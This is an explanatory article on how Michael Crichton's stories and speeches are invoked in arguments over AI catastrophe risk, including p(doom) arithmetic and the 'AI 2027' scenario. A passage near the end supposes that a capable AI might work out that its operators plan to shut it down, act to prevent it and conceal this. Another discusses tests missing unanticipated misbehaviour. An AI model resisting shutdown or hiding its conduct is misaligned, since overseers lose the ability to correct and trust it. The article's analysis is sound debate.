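# Michael Crichton in the Debate over AI Risk

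## What did Crichton write and say that people now apply to AI?

Michael Crichton (1942–2008) was an American novelist, screenwriter and film director whose best-known stories are about technologies that escape their makers' control. In the 2000s he also gave speeches and wrote essays attacking scientific consensus, speculation about the future, and the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible grave harm justifies restricting an activity before the harm is proven. Both the stories and the nonfiction now come up in the debate over artificial intelligence. AI-risk advocates, who argue that people must act now because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, cite the stories as warnings. The speeches fit the views of AI-risk skeptics, who regard catastrophic AI risk as improbable, unproven or a distraction. An invocation is an explicit citation of Crichton or his work in an argument about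 AI, whereas a parallel argument is one in which someone reasons about AI much as Crichton reasoned about dinosaurs or the climate, without citing him.

Crichton studied anthropology at Harvard and took his medical degree there in 1969, paying his way through medical school by writing paperback thrillers under pseudonyms. He never practiced medicine. *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1969 novel about scientists trying to contain a lethal microorganism from space, made his name, and his books have since sold more than 200 million copies. He also directed films and created the hospital drama *ER*. He died of cancer on November 4, 2008 (Smithsonian magazine, *'Jurassic Park' Novelist Dies at 66*), fourteen years before the release of ChatGPT. The title of Scientific American's obituary, *Michael Crichton, sci-fi novelist and global warming skeptic, is dead*, reflects both sides of his reputation. The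 Yale historian Radin writes in *Michael Crichton* that his name had become synonymous with the mixed wonder and fear that late twentieth-century science aroused.

### Three stories of lost control

*Westworld*, which Crichton wrote and directed in 1973, takes place in a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live out fantasies among lifelike androids. The resort has three worlds: a Western town, a medieval castle and a Roman city. Its main safeguard is that the guns will not fire at a living body. Technicians notice breakdowns in two of the worlds, and the trouble appears to spread to the third. A robotic rattlesnake bites a guest, an android servant refuses a guest's advances, and an android knight kills a man in a sword fight. The supervisors then cut the power, which traps them in the control room, where they suffocate. The androids keep killing on reserve power, and one of them, the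 Gunslinger, hunts the last guest through the park.

The film hardly explains why the machines turn on people. Vincent Canby, reviewing it for the *New York Times*, complained that the screenplay offered nothing better than an epidemic of "central mechanism psychosis." Crichton thought audiences had misread the film as a warning about technology. He said his real target was corporate greed, and he pointed to a scene in which the staff discuss whether to close the resort. The movie, he said, was as much about that decision as about anything else, so on his account the staff's decision is a failure of control that comes before the failure of the machines.

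Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created the HBO series "Westworld," which ran from 2016 to 2022, years after Crichton's death. They introduced the androids who become conscious and resent their treatment. In Crichton's 1973 film, the androids have no discernible inner life. Anyone who cites "Westworld" on machine consciousness is almost certainly citing the series.

The 1990 novel *Jurassic Park* gives a more detailed account of failure. John Hammond's company InGen has secretly cloned dinosaurs from ancient DNA and put them on a remote Costa Rican island, which he plans to open as a theme park. His scientists have taken several precautions: every animal is female and has a genetic defect that should stop it from surviving outside captivity, and electric fences surround the enclosures. Ian Malcolm, a mathematician who works on chaos theory (the study of systems in which tiny initial differences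 can lead to very different outcomes), predicts that the park will fail anyway.

The precautions fail for unrelated reasons. The scientists filled gaps in the dinosaur DNA with frog DNA, which lets some of the females turn male and the animals breed. The staff don't notice because their computer system counts only up to the number of animals they expect. Dennis Nedry, the chief programmer, is angry about unpaid extra work and has agreed to steal embryos for a rival firm. He uses a backdoor in his own software to switch off the security systems, which also shuts off the fences. When the chief engineer reboots the computers to undo the sabotage, nobody realizes that the main generators have stayed off. The auxiliary generator then stops, the whole island loses power, and the velociraptors escape. By the end, some animals seem to have reached the mainland.

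Steven Spielberg's 1993 film keeps the novel's outline but drops much of its argument. Crichton, who worked on the early screenplay, accepted this, saying that a movie of that kind was no place for extended discussion of the scientific paradigm. This affected later debate, because most people remember the film's Malcolm and his remark about what scientists could do and whether they should. In the novel, Malcolm talks at length about why complicated systems can't be predicted. Crichton first conceived him as a minor character and added much of that material late.

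In *Prey* (2002), a company called Xymos uses bacteria to manufacture microscopic nanorobots at a plant in the Nevada desert. Jack Forman, an unemployed programmer whose wife is a Xymos executive, arrives to help and hears that badly installed filters let some of the material blow outside. In the desert the robots have formed solar-powered swarms that quickly reproduce and evolve. They hunt animals using code that Forman once wrote, and they learn to imitate how people look and move. A second strain lives inside human hosts and influences their decisions while slowly consuming them. Forman eventually discovers that the story about the filters was false. Xymos had released a swarm on purpose so that it would evolve to cope with wind, and had called for help only when it could no longer control the swarms.

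Of the three, *Prey* comes closest to being about AI. Its swarms run on distributed artificial intelligence, in which many simple programs interact to produce behavior that no programmer specified, and on genetic algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection. The danger comes from how the software changes after its makers release it. *Westworld* is about AI in the looser sense that its androids perceive, act and follow programs, but it barely explains why they malfunction, so viewers can't learn much from it about how a real system might. *Jurassic Park* is not about AI and applies to it only by analogy, since its computers run ordinary control software and its danger is biological.

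Two features of the plots matter for that analogy. In both parks, trying to regain control through the power supply makes things worse. People also do much of the damage. Nedry opens the fences to commit a theft, and Xymos lets the swarm out as a shortcut in product development. Neither the dinosaurs nor the first swarms plan an escape.

### The speeches and essays

Between 2002 and 2005 Crichton set out his views on prediction and science in his own voice. His subjects were journalism, climate and conservation, so any application of his arguments to AI is someone else's. These are the main texts.

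- **"Why Speculate?"**, International Leadership Forum, La Jolla, California, April 26, 2002. Crichton (2002) argued that speculation in the media is worthless because nobody knows the future, and that this goes for specialists as much as for pundits. The speech is also the source of "Gell-Mann amnesia," his name for noticing a newspaper's errors on a subject one knows and then trusting it on other subjects. He had once discussed the effect with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that a famous name would make it sound more important.
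- **"Aliens Cause Global Warming"**, the Michelin Lecture at the California Institute of Technology, January 17, 2003. The thesis of Crichton (2003), in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, is that scientists have let guesses pass as science for the sake of policy, and that they appeal to consensus where the evidence is weak. He traced the habit from the search for extraterrestrial life through nuclear winter and second-hand smoke to climate change.
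- **"Environmentalism as Religion"**, Commonwealth Club, San Francisco, September 15, 2003. Here Crichton (2003), in *Environmentalism as Religion*, held that environmentalism had taken over the shape of Judeo-Christian belief, with an Eden, a fall and a day of judgment, and that it needed to return to verifiable science.
- **The author's message in *State of Fear***, December 2004. The novel is about eco-terrorists who stage disasters to publicize global warming. In the message that follows it, Crichton concluded that people know far too little about the environment to justify their certainty about its future, and he called the precautionary principle self-contradictory.
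- **A talk on complexity and environmental management**, Washington Center for Complexity and Public Policy, November 6, 2005. Crichton's thesis, in the summary that Sheeple Liberation's *Michael Crichton on Complexity Theory and Environmental Management* (2007) reproduced, was that nobody can manage an environment well without complexity theory, and his cautionary example was the history of Yellowstone Park. Another blog post, Never Yet Melted's *Michael Crichton's 11/6 Speech in Washington on Complexity* (2005), quotes his complaint that most people assume linearity in a largely non-linear world.

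The texts vary more than their reputation suggests. "Why Speculate?" is partly comic. Crichton announced at the start that he would make assertions without factual support, in keeping with the trend he was attacking. In *State of Fear* he accepted that carbon dioxide was increasing and that human activity was probably the cause. He then put future warming at 0.812436 degrees, using absurd precision to make fun of such forecasts because he thought they were all guesses.

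They also contain serious errors. Crichton told the Commonwealth Club that second-hand smoke was not a health hazard to anyone, which is false. Peter Doran, the lead author of an Antarctic study that *State of Fear* drew on, wrote that the novel had misused his results as evidence against global warming. The news organization Knight Ridder interviewed 18 American climate scientists about the book, and 16 said that Crichton was bending the data. These errors count against treating him as a careful judge of evidence, but they don't refute his general argument about prediction.

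People began using the speeches in policy debates almost at once. Three months after the San Francisco speech, Mannix (2003) submitted the full text to the White House Office of Management and Budget, in an email titled *Crichton speech*, as a comment on proposed guidelines for scientific peer review. Senator Jim Inhofe, who had called global warming a hoax, later made *State of Fear* required reading for the Senate environment committee and had Crichton testify before it in September 2005.

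Malcolm's idea that complex systems are unpredictable runs through both the novels and the speeches. In *Jurassic Park* this is a reason not to build the park, but by 2004 Crichton was using it as a reason to distrust people who forecast disaster and propose to prevent it. In the author's message he complained that environmental activists had failed to absorb chaos theory and the study of complex systems, and said that no one can manage such a system through litigation.

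### What Crichton said about controlling technology

Crichton spoke about the hazards of technology well before his climate speeches, and with more sympathy for people who worried about such hazards. On August 21, 1993, a few weeks after Spielberg's film opened, he lectured at the Field Museum in Chicago. According to Meyerson Strategy, a blog that published the recording, he said he had "no hope" of government serving as a watchdog over biotechnology, which he described as "changing every two minutes." He wanted the scientists themselves to exercise caution. He also said that a writer can show future technology as wonderful, which often makes a dull story, or as dangerous, and that he had tended to choose danger.

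That admission matters when people treat the novels as forecasts. Crichton claimed little foresight. When Rezek and Sheff (1999) asked him in *Playboy Interview* about books that seemed to anticipate events, he answered that *Airframe*, his novel about an airliner accident, was based on real incidents. People had also called *Twister* prophetic because tornadoes struck when it opened, but the film had come out in May, during tornado season. Still, he said some of the coincidences had surprised him.

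Crichton gave his fullest answer to the charge that *Jurassic Park* was antiscience in the same interview, whose transcript Sheff has published as *Michael Crichton*. He said people had told him to his face that he was feeding public fear and holding science back, which he called "baloney." If the story discouraged interest in science, he asked, why were so many natural history museums putting on *Jurassic Park* exhibitions? He thought such stories aroused more enthusiasm than scientists generally could. He added that society was already a giant cheerleader for science and technology, and that their promises seldom came true. He could remember when people expected television to bring universal education, but it had become an advertising medium.

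The point about museums is weaker than he made it sound. A full dinosaur hall shows that people like dinosaurs, but they could still be growing more afraid of genetic engineering. The second half of the reply is stronger because he defends criticism of technology as a counterweight to salesmanship, and that argument does not depend on the film being harmless.

Crichton said he did worry about science advancing without consideration of its consequences. His example was the arrival of mechanical respirators in hospitals when he was in medical school in the 1960s. The machines saved accident victims who needed help through a crisis, but they also kept alive patients who would earlier have died of pneumonia, so doctors had to decide when to turn a machine off. In Sheff's transcript, he recalls that hospitals had the respirators well before anyone had begun to debate that question. He thought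 cloning was heading the same way. He also said he knew biotechnology researchers who had dropped lines of work they considered too dangerous, which is the voluntary caution he had wished for in Chicago.

Crichton later proposed changes to institutions, though few of them involved restraint. In the San Francisco speech, he called for a new environmental body modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. It would test claims about harm and fund more than one group to do the same research, to get honest results. His last novel on biotechnology, *Next* (2006), came with a list of policy proposals, which *'Next' and Michael Crichton's Five-Step Program for Biotechnology Law Reform* (Contreras, 2008) describes and criticizes. Crichton wanted to end gene patents, set clear guidelines on the use of human tissue, pass laws to make data about gene testing public, and repeal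 the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own patents on federally funded research. He also wanted to avoid bans on research. AI-risk advocates who invoke *Jurassic Park* in favor of halting AI development are therefore asking for something that Crichton advised against for biotechnology, the technology he wrote about most.

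## How do people who warn about AI use his stories?

Columnists, bloggers and podcasters make most of the comparisons between Crichton's stories and AI, and they usually use them to criticize AI companies. They read *Jurassic Park* as a story about reckless businessmen and conclude that someone should slow down or supervise the AI industry. Few of them use the dinosaurs to argue that AI could cause human extinction, which many AI-risk advocates fear most.

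### Hammond as an AI executive

*Dreams of future past*, a spring 2026 newsletter essay by the former *New York Times* reporter Alex Berenson, makes the most direct comparison. It likens John Hammond, whom Berenson calls a showman and entrepreneur, to an AI industry whose leading companies say they are cautious but, in his view, put speed ahead of safety. Berenson brings Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, into the comparison only in a footnote. The note follows his remark that Hammond is "not a scientist" and cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman lacks extensive expertise in coding or machine learning.

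Berenson thinks the pressure is worse than anything in the novel, because the AI companies are chasing trillions rather than the billions Crichton imagined. He wants "a deep pause" but doesn't expect one. He doesn't claim to know whether AI will destroy humanity, put a lot of people out of work or turn out to be a very smart search engine. His case for pausing rests on that uncertainty and on distrust of the companies, so it appeals to the precautionary principle, which Crichton attacked in *State of Fear*.

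It matters which Hammond a writer has in mind. Mockingbird's *Welcome to JP* (2016) points out that the film's Hammond is a kindly fool, while the novel's is a ruthless billionaire who lies to potential investors about how sophisticated his technology is. The novel's Hammond tells his chief geneticist, Henry Wu, that he would never help mankind, because governments interfere with the price of medicines. AI executives talk more like the film's Hammond, so a writer who compares them to the novel's is claiming that their benevolence is fake.

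Andrew Liptak makes that claim about technology companies in general, not AI in particular. In *Cautionary Tale*, he calls Hammond "a model technology CEO" who could run Facebook, Tesla or Uber, and compares him with Elon Musk, who answers criticism of his companies' safety records by pointing to their benefits for humanity. The comparison with a reckless founder fits any company whose head dismisses bad news, so it can support a demand for outside inspection, but it can't show that AI is more dangerous than a car or a rocket.

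Wolfgang Kerler is more interested in the market around Hammond. In an August 2025 article for 1E9, *Warum der 35 Jahre alte Roman Jurassic Park perfekt zum KI-Hype passt* ("Why the 35-year-old novel *Jurassic Park* fits the AI hype perfectly"), he read the dinosaurs as an allegory of generative AI. He described an impressive invention that takes on a life of its own, released by makers who don't fully understand it but expect billions in revenue. Kerler draws on the novel's introduction, where Crichton (1990) complained that genetic research was going on "in secret, and in haste, and for profit." The passage reminds him of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which promise AI for the good of humanity but prefer not to let outsiders look closely at the technology.

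In the same introduction, Crichton predicted that by the end of the 1990s biotechnology would affect everyday life more than computers, and it did not. Kerler grants that Crichton exaggerated the coming biotechnology revolution, but he calls the warning about hasty commercialization timeless. That judgment is too lenient, because biotechnology companies did grow quickly and chase profits, and no disaster like InGen's followed. Haste and greed don't lead to catastrophe by themselves.

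Crichton also worried that biotechnology was too widespread to supervise. He counted more than two thousand American laboratories working on it, compared with about a dozen companies at the start of the computer age. A handful of companies lead development of the most capable AI, which should make them easier to supervise than those laboratories.

The Resilience Brief's podcast episode *The Jurassic Park Problem* calls Hammond "a cautionary tale about venture capital." Discussing an essay by Stephen Wilson, it compares businesses that rushed to adopt ChatGPT to a park that opens before anyone has wired the fences. Its example is Samsung, whose engineers pasted confidential source code into the chatbot in 2023. In the episode's account, Wilson mainly fears that people will become mentally dependent on AI, and he considers the Hollywood story of machines ending the world a distraction. He wants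 external oversight like that in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

Hammond cites his investors as a reason to hurry, but they are also the reason outside experts inspect the island at all, and Mockingbird describes their lawyer as the novel's voice of reason. Reading Hammond's story as a tale about investors is therefore only half right.

### Machines that imitate people

Stephan Kapustka uses *Prey* to warn about chatbots in *How the Author of Jurassic Park Foresaw the Dangers of AI Chatbots* (The American Spectator, 2026). He begins with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had written that a detailed exchange with Anthropic's chatbot Claude led him to consider it conscious. Kapustka thinks Dawkins mistook imitation for consciousness. He compares chatbots to the milder strain of swarm in *Prey*, which copies the appearance and behavior of the people it is consuming. He also cites one survey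 in which nearly three-quarters of teenagers used chatbots for companionship, and another in which one in five reported an explicitly romantic relationship with one.

Kapustka concludes that the biggest risk is people projecting humanity onto systems designed to mimic them, not AI becoming conscious and overthrowing us. That puts him closer to the AI-risk skeptics on catastrophe. To reach this conclusion, he has to leave out half of Crichton's plot. The swarms imitate people in order to spread, and they do take over their hosts. Chatbots are companionable because companies design them that way, as Kapustka says, so they resemble a parasite only loosely.

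He also describes the first swarm's release as an accident, but in the novel that is only the cover story. The company deliberately uses the outside world as its test site, which would have made at least as good a warning about AI.

*Westworld* is the more familiar example of machines that pass for people. The HBO series would have hurt Kapustka's argument, because its androids are conscious, which is roughly what Dawkins takes Claude to be. Crichton's film would have supported the argument better, because its guests flirt and fight with machines that aren't conscious.

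### Who cites Crichton

Few of the people who invoke the stories are scientists or officials. One exception is Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who wrote about Crichton, the big technology companies and AI in the *New Yorker* in January 2025. The opening, which appears in RealClearBooks' *What Michael Crichton Reveals About Big Tech and A.I*, describes how Crichton came to write *The Andromeda Strain*. He had struggled with the novel for years, and he said in 1969 that he knew he could write it once he learned that NASA's moon program had a complicated quarantine procedure to guard against organisms that nobody had ever found.

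Newport is not simply an AI-risk advocate, however. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he accuses AI companies of solemnly describing the harms their models will cause while acting as if they can do nothing about them.

Musk, whom Liptak compares to Hammond, runs an AI developer as well as Tesla and SpaceX. He also cites Crichton, but for his criticism of the press. Carr (2024) writes in *Why Tech Billionaires Love the Author of Jurassic Park* that Musk and the investor Vinod Khosla have embraced Crichton's idea of Gell-Mann amnesia, and that technology leaders use it to dismiss their critics.

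Legislators have a reason to avoid mentioning *Jurassic Park*, since an opponent could use the association to make the danger of AI look invented. Senator Richard Blumenthal distanced the subject from science fiction when he opened a 2023 hearing on AI regulation. "The future is not science fiction or fantasy," he said, in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

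Crichton's name can carry that association even when no book is mentioned. In 2017 a columnist in The Daily Utah Chronicle, a student newspaper, wrote that people had typically left the idea of AI spiraling out of control to "the likes of H.G. Wells and Michael Crichton." Here "Michael Crichton" means something close to "far-fetched," and the columnist went on to argue that many researchers took the threat seriously. The adjective "Crichtonesque" seems to be rare in arguments about AI. Berenson, Kapustka and Liptak all write about him at length without using it.

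### Malcolm's two famous lines

In the film, Ian Malcolm tells Hammond over lunch, before anything has gone wrong, that his scientists were "so preoccupied with whether or not they could" that they didn't stop to think if they should. In the novel, the speech comes late, when Malcolm is badly injured and on morphine. He tells the paleobotanist Ellie Sattler that scientists care about accomplishment, so they are "focused on whether they can do something" and never ask whether they should.

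In the film, Malcolm accuses one company's staff, but in the novel he accuses scientists in general and explains their behavior. He says they believe that discovery is inevitable and that someone else will do it if they don't, so each tries to be first. Berenson quotes this longer version, which fits AI better than the film's famous line. If AI executives keep describing the harms of their systems, as Newport complains, they have almost certainly asked whether they should build them. Malcolm's point about the race helps explain why they carry on anyway. One of Berenson's readers made the same point, commenting that each chief executive thinks it better to light the fire himself than to let the other guy do it.

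The rest of the speech is harder to use. Malcolm insists that there have been no real advances, arguing that housework takes as long as it did in 1930 and that cave painters worked only twenty hours a week. He wants to remove from power the narrow technical thinkers he calls "thintelligent." Berenson ends his excerpt at "It's time for a change." In the novel, Sattler then asks whether Malcolm means before we destroy the planet, and he replies, "That's the last thing I would worry about." He later explains that the planet will survive but people are in danger, so his answer suits an AI-risk advocate better than it first appears to.

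"Life finds a way," which Wilson borrowed for the title of his essay, is a weaker argument. Malcolm means it as a generalization about evolution, that life escapes all barriers. That is an exaggeration even for animals, since zoos keep most of theirs from escaping. It also depends on reproduction and natural selection, and AI models don't breed. People who warn about AI can point to a comparable mechanism in training, which reinforces whatever behavior scores well, including shortcuts the designers never anticipated. But the evidence for that comes from training AI systems, and Malcolm's line adds nothing to it.

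### The animal count

Berenson, Kapustka and Liptak all omit Crichton's most useful illustration for AI. The park's computer counts the dinosaurs through sensors that cover 92 percent of the land. To speed up the count, the operator enters the expected number of animals, and the program stops looking once it has found that many. The staff always enter 238 because they know how many animals they have released and believe that none can breed, so the screen shows 238.

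After the visitors find a piece of velociraptor eggshell, Malcolm asks the chief engineer, John Arnold, to search for 239 animals. The program finds 239. Malcolm then asks for 300, and the program finds 292 and displays an error message because it can't find the rest. This is the first total that anyone should trust, though Hammond takes the error message as proof of a malfunction.

| Species | Expected | Found | Surplus |
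|---|---|---|---|
| Velociraptors | 8 | 37 | 29 |
| Procompsognathids | 49 | 65 | 16 |
| Othnielia | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| Maiasaurs | 21 | 22 | 1 |
| Hypsilophodontids | 33 | 34 | 1 |
| Ten other species | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| Total | 238 | 292 | 54 |

If N animals are within range of the sensors and the operator enters the number E, the program reports the smaller of the two. When E is 238, a lower reading means that animals are missing, but a reading of 238 means only that there are at least 238. The operator can learn the size of a surplus only by setting E higher than N, so the search for 300 animals was informative only because it found fewer than 300. Velociraptors, the animals the staff most need to track, make up more than half of the surplus.

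In the novel, the program can search for more animals than expected, although the fan encyclopedia Jurassic-Pedia's *Computer Tally (C/N)* blames the miscount on its inability to do so. Arnold admits that the staff used 238 as the expected number every time because they assumed there couldn't be more. They also missed a clue in their own records. They had released the procompsognathids in three batches, six months apart, so a graph of the animals' heights should have had three peaks, but it had the single bell curve of a breeding population.

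Developers can make the same mistake when they test an AI model. If they test only for the kinds of misbehavior they have already thought of, they learn nothing about any other kind from a clean result. They can also use Malcolm's remedy, which is to look for more than they expect to find and to check whether the data have the shape their assumptions predict. The comparison doesn't depend on AI resembling dinosaurs, because the flaw is in the measurement. The example doesn't show how often real tests of AI miss something important.

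### How well the comparison fits

The comparison is strongest on how companies behave. In *Jurassic Park*, Wu wants to replace the dinosaurs with a slower, more docile version. Hammond, who has already hurried the animals to adulthood because he has "investors to consider," refuses. In a 2024 blog post, *Will Artifical Intelligence be our Jurassic Park?*, tmonster guesses that researchers and managers at AI companies have had similar conversations.

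The Samsung leak is a smaller example of misplaced confidence in containment. The hosts of The Resilience Brief complain that nobody really fixed the underlying weakness and that employees were just told to stop, which is close to how Hammond treats bad news. But Samsung's own staff leaked the code, and no AI system escaped. Secrecy is a partial match, since InGen hid the existence of its dinosaurs, whereas AI companies advertise their products but withhold the details of how they make them.

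In the blog post, tmonster also explains the choice of dinosaurs over another risky product, arguing that a car or a plane does what its operator makes it do, while dinosaurs and AI can act without instructions and in ways that people can't always explain. That was partly a prediction in 2024, and the spread of AI agents has since made it a fair description.

Dinosaurs are poor stand-ins for software in other respects. They live on an island about a hundred miles offshore, and although a few seem to escape, each animal can be in only one place and takes time to reproduce. Anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them quickly and run the copies on any suitable hardware. The dinosaurs also don't plan, whereas a capable AI system might work out that its operators intended to shut it down and take steps to prevent it. The novel therefore understates what AI-risk advocates fear, and a reader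 who pictures AI as a dangerous animal may watch for open aggression when the warning sign would be concealment.

Everyone in the novel also takes for granted that a loose velociraptor will attack people, so the only question is whether the fences will hold. AI-risk skeptics doubt that an AI system would do catastrophic harm if it got loose, so they can agree with everything Crichton wrote about bad fences without changing their minds.

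Stopping also means giving up much less in the novel. If Hammond had abandoned the park before it opened, the world would have lost an amusement and his investors would have lost their money. A pause in AI would mean losing more. Berenson himself says that AI systems have become better at reading MRI scans since 2023, and Blumenthal spoke of curing diseases in the same remarks that warned against delay. Anyone who wants a pause has to weigh those losses against the danger, and *Jurassic Park* is little help with that because Crichton's park offers so little that anyone would miss.

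## Do his speeches support skepticism about AI risk?

In his speeches, Crichton argued that before anything has gone wrong, a warning should count for very little unless somebody can test it, a question he doesn't address in his stories. Applied to AI, his argument is a good objection to precise estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to think the chance is small.

### From the Drake equation to consensus

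The Caltech lecture starts with the astronomer Frank Drake, who in the early 1960s listed what one would need to know to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy people might detect. Crichton gave the equation in this form:

N = N* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

N* is the number of stars in the Milky Way, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of planets per star that could support life. The next three terms are the fractions of planets where life evolves, becomes intelligent and communicates. The last term is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which its civilization communicates.

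Crichton said that nobody can know any of the terms in the Drake equation, so people fill them in with guesses, which are "merely expressions of prejudice." The answer can then be anything from billions to zero, and "an expression that can mean anything means nothing." He overstated how little can be known about the terms. One of them is the fraction of stars that have planets. Astronomers were already finding planets around other stars when he spoke, and they now know that planets are common.

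Crichton next turned to nuclear winter. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, said that no one could estimate how much a nuclear war would damage the environment. Four years later Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and three colleagues used a computer model to make an estimate. By Crichton's account, they found that a 5,000-megaton war would lower temperatures by more than 35 degrees Celsius for three months. He wrote out the equation he thought the result was based on, which multiplied the number of warheads by their size, the flammability of their targets and other factors. He conceded that the scientists had never stated such an equation and had tried different war scenarios, but he insisted that the remaining variables were unknowable.

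He also objected to the publicity. Sagan announced the finding in a Sunday newspaper supplement before the scientific papers came out, and physicists who thought the work was poor kept fairly quiet because they didn't want to seem to favor nuclear war. In 1991 Sagan predicted that burning oil wells in Kuwait would cause a "year without a summer," and they didn't. But climate scientists using better models have since found again that a large nuclear war would cause severe cooling, so Crichton was premature in calling nuclear winter a meaningless formula.

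In the lecture, Crichton criticized an appeal to consensus by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. At the conference that launched the idea of nuclear winter, someone reminded Ehrlich that scientists had once expected nothing to grow at Hiroshima for 75 years, although melons were growing there the next year. Ehrlich replied that individual scientists say absurd things, but that the nuclear winter prediction was the consensus of a very large group. Crichton argued that consensus is the business of politics, and that science needs only one investigator with results others can reproduce. He said that nobody cites a consensus on the distance to the sun, and included childbed fever, pellagra and continental drift among his examples of a mistaken consensus.

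### Speculation and Gell-Mann amnesia

In "Why Speculate?" Crichton extended the complaint to nearly all talk about the future. He said that a magazine had tracked pundits' guesses and found them no better than chance. He also said that the left had wrongly predicted misery from Bill Clinton's welfare reform, and that the right had wrongly predicted that businesses would close when the minimum wage rose. He argued that people keep speculating because speculation is cheap to produce and nobody remembers the wrong guesses.

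For contrast, Crichton described a doctor he had met on a plane who had worked on a drug trial run by four teams that were forbidden to meet. The doctor was afraid that regulators would throw out two years of work because he had chatted with a member of another team in an airport lounge. Crichton said people must go to such lengths to get reliable information.

No one can run a trial like that on an event that would happen only once. Anyone who accepts nothing less can't make any claims about human extinction, including reassuring ones. Crichton also counted the Y2K computer bug as a false alarm, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the uneventful New Year doesn't settle whether the warnings were wrong. If people take precautions against AI and nothing terrible happens, the same dispute will arise.

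Crichton used Gell-Mann amnesia to explain why speculation gets so much credit. He contrasted newspaper readers with courts, which have a maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything. The maxim is a useful warning against lazy trust, including trust in coverage of AI. A programmer who catches a newspaper misdescribing a chatbot should trust its other articles on AI less, whether they are reassuring or frightening. But the maxim is a bad rule if taken literally, because a newspaper has many reporters. It would also require readers to reject the whole Caltech lecture, since Crichton was wrong in it about second-hand smoke.

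People who worry about AI risk use the term too. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the extinction risk seriously, applied it to a House hearing on AI. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had illustrated a rogue AI army with a clip he said was from *The Matrix*, though Mowshowitz says it was not. Mowshowitz wrote that Congress often lives in a "half-right associative Gell-Mann Amnesia world," but added that such thinking can still lead people to obvious truths. He approved of Krishnamoorthi's conclusion that nobody should release AI until they know it is safe. Mowshowitz uses the term loosely and doesn't mention Crichton, so this is a borderline invocation at most. He also goes against the courtroom maxim by accepting a conclusion from a man who had just got his facts wrong.

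### Skeptics who argue the same way

AI-risk skeptics seem to cite these speeches rarely, if at all. The security researcher Dan Geer summarized and quoted "Why Speculate?" in December 2015, but he was writing about computer security (Geer, 2015). Musk and Khosla have invoked Gell-Mann amnesia, but to complain about the press. The skeptics do make similar arguments, but the similarity isn't evidence that they got them from Crichton, because people distrusted prophets long before him.

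The argument that most often parallels Crichton's is a list of failed prophecies. Crichton cited Ehrlich's forecasts of mass famine. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2023, cited the geologist Colin Campbell's 2002 prediction that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the results might include human extinction. It concluded that people should be skeptical of fears about AI. *No sacred cows*, in The Spectator Australia, said that the "new Jeremiahs" of AI appeared just as the market for climate alarmism collapsed. This resembles Crichton's account of how one scare prepares the way for the next.

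Crichton's lists of failed predictions are good evidence that people who confidently announce disasters are often wrong. They are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. Any list of past extinction predictions would contain only failures, whether the danger was small or large.

Other skeptics criticize the forecasters. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (September 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. His view of specialists is close to Crichton's. But working at an AI company gives people reasons to play down the danger as well as to exaggerate the power of the product.

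That November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quoted and challenged "AI 2027," a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He noted that "AI 2027" had called 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year, though the median estimates were somewhat later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Four days later Pinker appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast, and the notes to Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, include the question of where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

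### Multiplying guesses about AI

Crichton asked this question about the Drake equation, and arithmetic shows why it is a good one. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things: someone builds AI that is more capable than people, it pursues goals of its own, those goals conflict with ours, it escapes control, nobody stops it in time, and the result is catastrophic. If the six are independent, the chance of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities.

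| Probability of each premise | Result with six premises | Result with nine premises |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 12% | 4% |
| 90% | 53% | 39% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% |

Differences that sound modest compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If one person puts each of the six premises at 50 percent and another puts each at 90 percent, their estimates differ by a factor of 34. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so people can choose inputs that produce almost any p(doom) they want. Splitting one premise into several also tends to lower the estimate, because people rarely assign high enough probabilities to the pieces. The premises probably aren't independent either. An AI capable enough to escape control is also harder to stop, so each later probability should assume that the earlier premises have come true, which raises the estimate.

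Rohit Krishnan deliberately built an equation of this kind. Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* multiplies nine factors, including whether an AI would be deceptive and how fast it would develop, and presents the result as AI's version of the Drake equation. Krishnan started out thinking that worries about AI were silly, and says that listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to the other side. He thinks Drake's equation helps organize a discussion, a use that Crichton barely allowed for. Krishnan's final figure was still lower than most other estimates, and readers immediately began arguing about his numbers.

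The political writer Richard Hanania makes the opposite calculation. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he points out that the doomers are wrong if even one of the arguments against them is right. If there are ten such arguments, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that the doomers are wrong is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. He then lists eight actual objections, such as that alignment will prove easy or that AI research will stagnate, and gives each a probability that he admits he made up. Together they yield an 88 percent chance that the doomers are wrong.

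One of Hanania's readers replied that there are also many ways AI could kill us, and only one has to work. With ten ways at 20 percent each, the same formula gives an 89 percent chance of doom. Neither calculation is evidence unless someone has grounds for the percentages and for treating the items as independent. Hanania concedes that some of his objections overlap and that the way he divides them is arbitrary.

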